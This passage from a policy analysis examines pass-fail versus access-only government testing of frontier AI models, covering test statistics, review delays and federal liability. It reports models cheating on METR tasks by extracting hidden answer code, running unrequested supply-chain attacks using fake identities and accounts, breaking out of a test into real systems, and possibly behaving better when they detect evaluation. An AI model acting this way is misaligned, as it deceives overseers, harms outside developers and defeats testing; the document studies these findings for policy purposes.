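With ten runs, a model that can take over the network once in 20 attempts on average passes about 60% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes 59 runs, but a 59-run test also fails almost half of the models that succeed once in 100 attempts. The number of runs is therefore part of the standard, and a contract that required only "no successful attacks" would not specify it.

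Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, or 0.02% of a $50 million contract. Sampling error is the easiest weakness in a pass mark to fix, but the extra runs would only give a better estimate of how the model does on Zero Energy.

How that compares with a real network is much less certain. AISI capped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), but an attacker could use more, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. AISI also regards its Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

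Other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The test understates the danger in some ways and overstates it in others, by unknown amounts.

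### Results that depend on scoring and scope

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a problem in June 2026 that more runs alone would not have solved. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates:

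| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

If a contract had set a limit of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the usual method and failed under the other two. There are arguments for each method. A model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown a skill that an attacker would value. METR considered none of the figures robust.

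METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An official deciding whether to worry could reasonably rely on that opinion, but a bidder that lost a contract because of a similar opinion would have no score to contest.

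The results of tests for unrequested harm also depend heavily on how the tests are designed. In September 2026 AISI reported how often OpenAI's models carried out supply-chain attacks during simulated tasks that didn't call for them. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI set aside some scenarios for early testing and used 90 others to measure behaviour. Most scenarios began partway through a long task, with a summary of the work so far, which let the testers control what the model knew.

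Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

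OpenAI built its own test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI ranked the two models the other way round, although both organisations tested them without the usual safeguards. OpenAI has an interest in a good result for its newest product, but the tests also put the models in different situations, so both results could be accurate. An agency that could buy only the better-behaved model would choose Astra if it relied on OpenAI's test and Sol if it relied on AISI's.

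Low rates can also have different causes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which covers a wider group of models, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. Some models that stopped short of an attack reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. If the pass mark were based on completed attacks, a model that got stuck would be rated as safe as one that held back on principle.

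Whether an action counts as unrequested depends on what the testers told the model. In a July 2026 test, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but intended them to attack only the simulated networks. Nineteen incidents followed, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. A company that failed such a test could dispute whether a system on neither list was off limits.

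### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave well only while it detects signs of a test, so good results may not show how it will behave in use. AISI said the main limitation of its September results was that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently after noticing that its surroundings were simulated. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra also lists awareness of evaluation as one limit on what the company's alignment tests can show.

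The direction of the error is unclear, because a model might behave better when it expects someone to be checking, or worse when it concludes that nobody in a simulation can get hurt. Real-world events give some reason to take bad results seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on its transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thought Astra might attempt its simulated attacks in the real world.

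Good results are harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A pass-fail condition would reward that drop in visible misbehaviour with a contract, which would give developers a reason to train away the visible signs. METR thinks a conventional pre-deployment test can't establish whether the underlying behaviour has gone too. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

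Deception is not the only difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that a system of several agents has many more sources of variation than a single model.

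### Where to put the pass mark

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that a test of dangerous capabilities should specify the harmful outcome, the threshold, and the person who might cause the harm. The test should then measure what the model adds to the tools that person already has.

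In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model helped people with little or no relevant training plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The team of Amazon researchers and outside specialists asked participants to plan attacks capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Some participants used the model, while others had only public tools such as a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. The model would therefore have failed in all four fields under a pass mark based on the quality of instruction, but in only one under a pass mark based on improved plans.

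Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold before the study and keeping early warning signs separate from confirmed findings. A contract could adopt both rules, so that a worrying benchmark score would trigger a controlled study and only the study could produce a fail. This would be fairer to bidders, though a study can also miss a real effect. An earlier RAND study that Gupta and colleagues describe compared 15 teams planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and found no statistically significant difference. With so few teams, that is weak evidence that the model was harmless.

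AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, found that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a safeguard test that required zero successful bypasses would have ruled out all of them. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A contract could therefore require a model to withstand a stated number of hours of expert attack. This is practical, but the number would be a policy choice about how much risk to tolerate, and the agency would have to defend it as one.

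Any mark tied to a particular test may also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, yet GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first try. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer yield useful information, although a set of harder ones still separates the models. Alder's contract would last 25 months, so its testing clause would need a procedure for replacing tests. Without one, the agency might by the second year be using a test that every model failed or every model passed.

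### The tested model and the model in use

A fail on a version with weakened safeguards is weak evidence about the product. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that it had launched the model with stricter protections. AISI similarly said that the safeguards missing from its September tests would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. A pass-fail test should therefore use the version that the agency's staff will have, with the same safeguards and the same access to tools and data.

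Even a test of the right version can become outdated when the developer changes the system. Mythos Preview went from 3 successes to 6 under the same name, and AISI warned that its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release. A pass that covered only the exact version tested would end with any small update, but one that covered the product name would let the developer replace nearly the whole system without a new test. A workable clause would list the changes that require a new test, such as newly trained weights, weaker filters, or permission to use new tools, and let the developer make other changes after a short check.

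Retests make it more likely that a model will pass by luck. If any success in ten runs counts as a fail, a model with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of passing a single test. If the developer can submit the unchanged model five times, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 43%. The contract should require evidence of a fix before each retest, or count the earlier runs as well.

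The contract also needs a rule for faulty tests. In 2026, a misconfigured setup at Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations, let a model that was supposed to have no internet access attack a real website. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer months later whether a faulty configuration affected the customer's test. The testers could correct their report under an access-only condition, but if the award depended on passing, the agency might already have signed with another company.

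### Uncertainty in other safety regimes

Supporters of a pass mark can reply that no safety regulator waits for certainty. Drug regulators approve medicines based on trials that are sometimes wrong, and a car's safety rating may rest on a few crash tests. AI developers also set thresholds for themselves. Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies whose safety frameworks tie whether they deploy a model to levels of risk. A company that uses uncertain tests to decide on its own releases has little basis for objecting when the government uses them in purchasing.

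This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty rules out every pass mark, but it is less convincing as a defence of the tests now available. A medicine stays chemically the same after approval, and a car usually cannot detect a test. When Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests, cars that had passed polluted far above the legal limit on the road. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road as well. The equivalent for AI would be to check the model during an agency's daily work, which GSA's clause already allows.

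A failing result is strongest when testers can reproduce it in the version the agency will use and when it concerns a harm that could arise from that use. Alder's attack code meets the first condition, since the testers obtained it with the safeguards on, but not the second. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that a particular group of testers, with a particular budget, found nothing serious enough to stop the purchase.

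An access-only condition can use weaker evidence because a false alarm does less harm. If a model breaks into a network in one run out of ten, officials can warn the owners of similar networks without knowing whether the true rate is 2% or 40%. Haigh did something similar after Zero Energy when he accepted that the simulation proved little about well-defended organisations but still urged companies to reassess their risks. AISI wrote that the behaviour in the incidents in its July test was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this was enough to warrant attention. Gupta and colleagues make the same distinction in their own field, where they value open-ended expert probing for showing that a danger exists but not for deciding whether a model gives a systematic advantage.

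However, access-only testing is no better protected against a model that recognises the test. Its clean reports deserve as much doubt as those from other tests, and an official who read "nothing found" as "safe" would be making the same mistake as one who passed a model after too few test runs.

### Secret questions and a secret standard

There is a strong case for keeping test questions secret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on known vulnerabilities. The company was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new internal set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Scale keeps DualChem private for the same reason. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST introduced a platform in July 2026 that uses exclusive data to grade models.

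Keeping the standard secret is different from keeping the test questions secret. A bidder can know that its model must resist 20 hours of expert attack, or stay within its assigned systems in all 59 test runs, without seeing the questions. Tillipman would keep prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring rubrics confidential, but not the standard. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company that lost business over the NSA's classified threshold could challenge the solicitation or the agency's evaluation of its bid, but perhaps not the underlying benchmark.

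The best argument for a secret standard is that developers can see from a published one how little they need to do. A company might train a model to score just below a limit on dangerous skill, or build safeguards that last 20 hours and fail in the 21st. This is a serious problem for limits on skill, because a developer could gain by having its model underperform, but it matters less for safeguards. If the questions are unseen and the testers vary their methods, the most reliable way to survive 20 hours of attack is to build good safeguards, which is what the agency wants.

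Secret test questions can contain errors that bidders can't point out because they can't see the questions. AISI's router fault became public because AISI described it in a report. A pass-fail condition would need a substitute for that openness, such as an outside reviewer with a security clearance who could examine the questions and the records of a disputed test. The agency could also give a developer whose model fails the transcripts of that model's runs, and publish old questions after retiring them. An access-only condition needs fewer safeguards, because a developer that disagrees with a secret test still has its contract.

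## How far a testing condition would delay commercial releases

A developer that keeps its contract after a bad test can still lose time to the test. The delay can come from three places:

- **A fixed waiting period.** The developer must hold the model back for a set number of days while officials examine it.
- **A queue.** The testers are busy with other companies' models.
- **Repair and retesting.** After a fail, the developer has to fix the model and submit it again.

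An access-only condition can delay a release through a waiting period and a queue. A pass-fail condition adds time for repair and retesting, which an access-only condition doesn't require before release.

### Why one customer's contract can hold up the others

A testing clause in a federal contract can delay commercial releases, because the same model usually serves both government and commercial customers, and the clause may require testing "before deployment" and define deployment as any release. Suppose a developer, Alder, plans to launch a new model on 1 March and the clause requires 30 days of testing first. Alder must hand over the model by 30 January or launch late. If the clause defined deployment as use by the agency, Alder could launch commercially on 1 March and only the agency would have to wait.

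Selling the government a separate version would not solve the problem, because the testers want to see the version the public is about to get. It would also be expensive. Tillipman points to Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to run separate federal and commercial lines. She adds that a contractor that certifies compliance can face liability under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes the certification false. Contractors therefore have reason to press for the same terms even from developers that have no federal contracts of their own.

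Alder could also turn the contract down. If the new model would bring in an extra $2 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $60 million, more than the $50 million contract. The real loss would be smaller because some customers would just buy later. Still, one agency's clause gives the government much less leverage than a standard clause that puts all of a developer's federal revenue at stake. Tillipman observes that contractors rarely walk away from the government and instead fight over the terms, and in May 2026 the fight was partly about the number of days.

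### From 90 days to 30

A leaked draft of the executive order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release (Gizmodo, *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

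AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had warned that 90 days was too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Gold and Holmes' *White House postpones executive order on AI* reported that some companies preferred about 14 days. Sacks also purportedly passed on a fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing regime, an objection that applies to a review of any length. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a tech industry source said that a company sharing its model with Washington for up to 90 days might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

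Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Axios reported that Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called this false and Meta disputed it; both said the conversations came after the decision, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, so the industry was not united against it.

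Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Trump signed it on 2 June with a 30-day window and few other substantive changes. According to WIRED, he approved it because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days. That political reason is little evidence of how long a good test takes.

The window can delay a public release by more or less than 30 days. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise their clients that the window ends when the model goes to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. But the window lasts at most 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that developers don't have to wait the full period,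 and that government tests could run alongside their own. A company that already spends three weeks testing a finished model would wait only nine more days if both sets of tests began together.

One real example, from before the framework was ready, is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reached general release 13 days after its limited release. Some companies had asked for a period of about that length in May. The limited release went at first to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and CAISI did more testing before the general release. OpenAI still objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* that it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks. If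 a 13-day partner stage followed a full 30-day window, the public would wait 43 days.

### Thirty days against a seven-week lead

How much a 30-day delay matters depends on how quickly a new model loses its advantage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median model at the top of that index stayed there for about seven weeks. Thirty days is about 60% of that time.

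The table compares four review periods with the seven-week lead and shows how many models would be under review at once at two submission rates. At the faster rate, five developers each submit a model every seven weeks. The slower rate is six models in three months, which Frazier and Rozenshtein take from an example by Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Both rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

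| Length of review | Share of a seven-week lead | Under review, five developers | Under review, six models in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (preferred by some companies) | 29% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 30 days (signed order) | 61% | 3.1 | 2 |
| 60 days | 122% | 6.1 | 4 |
| 90 days (May draft) | 184% | 9.2 | 6 |

The percentages overstate the competitive harm if every leading developer has to wait. Suppose Alder's model would lead for 49 days before Birch overtook it. If only Alder waits 30 days, it leads for 19. If both wait, Alder still leads for 49. A delay that applies to all federal suppliers would therefore have little effect on competition among them, but it would help companies outside the arrangement catch up, including foreign developers that sell nothing to the US government. This is the more serious form of the argument about China. Its strength depends on how far behind those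 companies are, since a month matters much more to a developer with a two-month lead than to one with a year's lead.

Customers would wait in either case. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn companies that rely on frontier models that the review could delay their access to new capabilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that delay is a real drawback but think the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks justifies it, though they grant that reasonable people can disagree.

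### Waiting for a tester

The number of models under review at once is the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. Five models every 49 days is about 0.1 a day, so with 30-day reviews, about three models would be under review at once. CAISI would need three full teams to keep up, and with fewer, a backlog would grow.

With two teams, CAISI could finish about 24 reviews in a year, while the five developers would submit about 37 models. At the end of the year, 11 models would be waiting, and the newest would wait more than five months for its 30-day review to begin. This calculation illustrates how quickly a small staff shortage would become unworkable. It is not a forecast, because developers would soon submit fewer models, press for exemptions or give up federal work.

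Three teams would be slightly too few even if submissions arrived at even intervals. If submissions arrived at random, a model would wait about nine days on average for its review to start with four teams, and about two days with five, by a standard approximation from queueing theory. With four teams, a 30-day review would therefore mean an average delay of about 39 days. Keeping the delay close to 30 days requires spare capacity, some of which would go unused in quiet months.

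A queue also delays competitors unequally. Under a fixed waiting period, Alder and Birch lose the same number of days, but in a queue, whichever submits a week later could lose several weeks more than the other. Whoever decides the order could give one developer a valuable advantage. First come, first served is fairer than case-by-case priority, though it would encourage developers to submit unfinished models to hold a place.

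The reviewing agencies' workload may grow faster than their staff. The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the NSA and CAISI each took 30 days to review a model, they would delay its release by 60 days working one after the other, but could keep the delay to 30 by working at the same time. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a CAISI budget of at least $100 million a year, more than six times what he says it is now.

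An access-only clause can protect developers from the queue by starting the 30 days when the developer delivers the model, not when the testers begin. If the government is short of testing capacity, it then loses testing time. This protection is much harder to provide with a pass-fail clause, because an untested model has neither passed nor failed.

### What a fail adds

Alder needed two months to fix its flaw and pass a retest. With a first review of 30 days, the total is about 90 days, as long as the window that Trump had refused to sign. Repairs can be faster, as when Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 within 19 days of its suspension, but neither the developer nor the testers can know in advance how long a fix will take.

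The average delay understates the delay for a developer whose model fails. Suppose one model in five fails, and each failure means 20 days of repair and another 30-day review. If every retest succeeds, the average delay across all models rises by only 10 days, but a developer whose model fails loses 50 days, slightly longer than the median leader stays at the top. The retests also add a fifth to the testers' workload, so the average number of models under review rises from about three to nearly four. These failures would then also delay companies that passed the first time.

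An ordinary award gate or use gate does not restrict commercial sales. The extra delay would reach commercial customers only if the clause barred any release before the model passed, or if Alder decided that launching a model that had just failed a government test would be too embarrassing or legally risky. Americans for Responsible Innovation's "greenlight" would make such a delay more likely, because federal eligibility would depend on approval for public release.

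### A deadline that ends in release

The American AI Security Act would put all three sources of delay into law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. It would impose a pre-release requirement on all developers of covered models, whether or not they sell to the government. As MeriTalk describes it, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

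Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government did not finish the review in time. Gottheimer answered the charge that the bill would slow innovation by saying it was about deploying AI safely and winning the race "the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

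The deadline limits the waiting period and the queue to a combined 60 days. It does not limit the time for repairs, so a recommendation that takes four months to carry out could delay the release by four months. The bill would work much better for developers if recommendations had to name a specific fix that both sides could verify, because a general instruction to make the model safer would give the NSA nearly open-ended control over the launch date.

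Releasing models automatically when the review period ends would spare companies the five-month wait, but a shortage of testers would then deprive the public of the check the law was meant to provide. If the NSA could complete only two 30-day reviews at a time and five developers submitted models every seven weeks, about one model in three would reach the public unreviewed. Reviewers short of time could also issue broad recommendations on the last day to prevent an automatic release, and a developer could benefit from submitting incomplete documentation and waiting for the review period to expire. The period should therefore start only when testers have everything they need.

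### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Medicine provides some evidence on how reviewers behave under a deadline. A 1992 law had drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return committed to finishing most reviews within a set time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most prominent safety warning.

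The study gives reason to worry that reviewers facing a deadline hurry and miss problems, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much harm deadlines do. Few drugs are withdrawn, and the 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal, arguing that the researchers' data contained errors and that the difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant when the agency used its own records. Carpenter and his co-authors made some corrections and defended their main conclusion.

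The pressure could be greater under the American AI Security Act, because a model could be released if the NSA reviewer missed the deadline. An FDA reviewer with doubts can miss a deadline without the drug automatically going on sale. The FDA also received money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, which a testing clause that set a deadline without adding staff would not replicate.

A deadline is safer in an access-only clause than in a pass-fail one because testers don't have to pass or fail the model when time runs out. They can report what they have found, list what they have not tried and continue testing after release. Under a pass-fail clause, a model passed in a hurry could stay in use at an agency for the rest of a 25-month contract. An agency that wants both a deadline and a pass mark could allow provisional use for low-risk tasks from the deadline until the testers finish.

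### Testing earlier, or gating only government use

Testing before the model is finished is the most direct way to shorten the wait. Sexton, who supports a mandatory release gate, wants evaluations to run throughout development and after release. If testers could complete 25 days of a 30-day review on earlier versions, the finished model would need only five more days of testing, about 10% of a seven-week lead. The developer would also learn about serious flaws early enough to fix them without delaying the launch.

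Earlier testing is limited because safeguards often arrive late, so testers can measure what an early version can do but not how well the finished product refuses. Further training can also change the results, as it did between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Under the White House framework, the government reportedly asks for models close to launch, which avoids wasted tests but puts most of the work in the period when delay costs most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Government testers with such access could do much of their work before the final 30 days, but each would be tied to one company for longer, and developers would have to trust them with more trade secrets.

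The other option is a use gate, which delays the agency's use of a new model but does not delay commercial customers. In many offices the delay does little harm, because staff can keep using the previous model while testers examine the new one. It does more harm to an agency that defends networks, which may need the new model as soon as attackers can buy it.

A use gate can protect the agency without advance access, but it can't warn hospitals and power companies before a dangerous model goes on sale. That warning is the main benefit of an access-only condition, so delaying a commercial launch is easier to justify under an access-only condition, even though its results carry no penalty. A contract could serve the two purposes separately by giving testers 30 days before public release, allowing the release after that whatever they had found, and applying a pass mark only to the agency's own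 use. If the 30 days started on delivery, Alder would lose at most 30 days of commercial sales, and only the agency would have to wait two months for repair and retesting.

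## Whether testing implies government approval, and who would be liable

Suppose government testers find that Alder's model writes working attack code, and Alder then advertises the model to hospitals as "tested by the US government before release". The claim is true, but a hospital might read it as approval and buy the model. If an attacker used the model against the hospital, the hospital might sue both Alder and the government, and Alder might cite the test in its defence.

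If testing implies government approval, it could mislead buyers, expose the government to lawsuits, and give developers a defence. These risks need separate answers, because a rule that reduces one can increase another. A fixed standard, for example, makes a pass more meaningful to buyers, but the government could be sued if officials fail to follow it.

### What buyers read into a test

Tillipman regards the "covered" designation in Executive Order 14409 as a risk label and notes that the government can assess any model, whether or not its developer volunteers. But taking part gives the developer a credential to show customers.

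She expects the credential to matter outside government too, as vendors' compliance documents did under Section 508, the accessibility law. Vendors wrote them to sell to agencies, and then other public bodies and private companies began to demand them. But those documents describe how a product compares with a published standard, while proof of taking part in an access-only test contains no result.

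An official examination can reassure people even when it approves nothing, as it did some of Bernard Madoff's investors. Madoff ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that the agency conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's advisory business but never checked his trades with an independent third party. The SEC gave Madoff no certificate, but The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures* quotes the inspector general's findings that he told hesitant investors about the examinations and that some found them reassuring. Alder could likewise cite an access-only test to reassure buyers, who would know that officials had examined the model and that Alder was still selling it.

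Buyers with more expertise may be harder to mislead. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* notes that many private firms looked at the same warning signs about Madoff and decided not to invest, although they had no power to demand his records. A large bank could likewise run its own tests on Alder's model. A rural hospital probably couldn't, and would have more reason to rely on the government's name.

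Research on medicines suggests that the problem is common. Schwartz and Woloshin (2011), in *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public*, surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults and found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The survey was about approval, so it can't show how people would read the weaker word "tested". But if so many people overestimate what approval means, some will probably mistake testing for approval.

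The two conditions would mislead buyers in different ways. Under an access-only condition, buyers could misjudge the result, because a model counts as "tested" whether testing produced ten findings or none. Under a pass-fail condition, Alder couldn't claim a pass while its flaw remained, but buyers could misjudge what a pass covered. A model that is safe enough to summarise benefit claims may be unsafe in a hospital system that lets it change prescriptions.

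Americans for Responsible Innovation's "greenlight for release" would go further, because the government would be approving the model for public release. Sexton accepts that such clearance is worth something only if officials have judged the model safe on the evidence. He contrasts this with the government's handling of Anthropic's Fable 5, when officials lifted the export restrictions without explaining their decision or describing what had made the model safe. Customers therefore could not tell from the model's return to the market whether officials had found it safe.

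### When an injured person could sue the government

The United States cannot be sued unless it consents. Until 1946, a person injured by a careless federal employee usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill granting compensation (Contino and Kuersten, 2023, *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*). The Federal Tort Claims Act then allowed people to sue the government over its employees' negligence in circumstances where a private person would be liable under state law. The government paid about $525 million in such claims in fiscal year 2022.

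Two exceptions to the Federal Tort Claims Act matter most for AI testing. The discretionary function exception shields the government from claims over decisions that involve judgement about public policy, even if those decisions were bad. The misrepresentation exception blocks claims from people who suffered losses because they relied on false information from the government.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) shows how the first exception protects testers. In 1973 a fire broke out in the lavatory of a Boeing 707, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The government had certified the aircraft's design in 1958, and the plaintiffs argued that the lavatory's waste bin had never met the fire rules. Nothing indicated that a federal inspector had ever looked at the bin. Manufacturers did the detailed checks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had fewer than 400 engineers,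 checked samples of their work.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court treated both the FAA's decision about how closely to supervise manufacturers, given its limited staff, and the inspectors' decisions about what to check under that system as policy choices. The FAA had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it". CAISI would have a similar argument if it tested Alder's model for cyber risks, ran out of time for chemistry, and someone later used the model to make a poison.

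*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows the limits of the protection. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral polio vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving legally required test data, and had later released a batch that it knew did not meet safety standards.

The U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Officials had no discretion to issue a licence without the required data. The regulations did not require them to test every batch, but the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of doing so and blocking any batch that failed. If that policy left no room for judgement, the exception did not cover an official's release of a failing batch. The Court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the family's allegations were true and did not decide whether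 the government was liable.

Together the two cases suggest that fixed, mandatory criteria expose the government more than discretionary testing does. The table applies them to Alder.

| What went wrong | Does the discretionary function exception protect the government? |
|---|---|
| Testers were free to choose their tests and left out chemistry | Probably |
| A rule required a chemistry test, but nobody ran it | Probably not |
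| A rule barred the use of models that failed, but an officer used one anyway | Probably not |
| Testers wrongly concluded that the safeguards met the standard | Depends on whether applying the standard involved policy judgement |
| A tester carelessly left the unreleased model on an open server | Probably not, since no policy choice was involved |

The inference is broadly right, but the pass mark is only one possible source of exposure to liability. That exposure depends on whether officials have orders that leave them no choice, and an access-only program could contain such orders too. For instance, if it required testers to send every serious finding to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 24 hours, a tester who forgot would be in the position described in the second row. A pass-fail condition that relied on an official's overall opinion would protect the government better, but it would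 be much less fair to bidders.

The outcome in the fourth row is the hardest to predict. In *Berkovitz*, the family said compliance was a matter of objective science, the government said it involved considerable policy judgement, and the Supreme Court left the question to the lower court. Checking compliance with an AI standard could count as either. Counting successful attacks in 59 runs looks like applying a technical rule, but deciding whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" leaves much more room for judgement.

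The last row is a risk under both conditions, and perhaps the most serious one, because a leaked model with its safeguards removed could do far more damage than a mistaken report. A government that wanted to limit its liability would therefore need to protect the models it received, however it used the test results.

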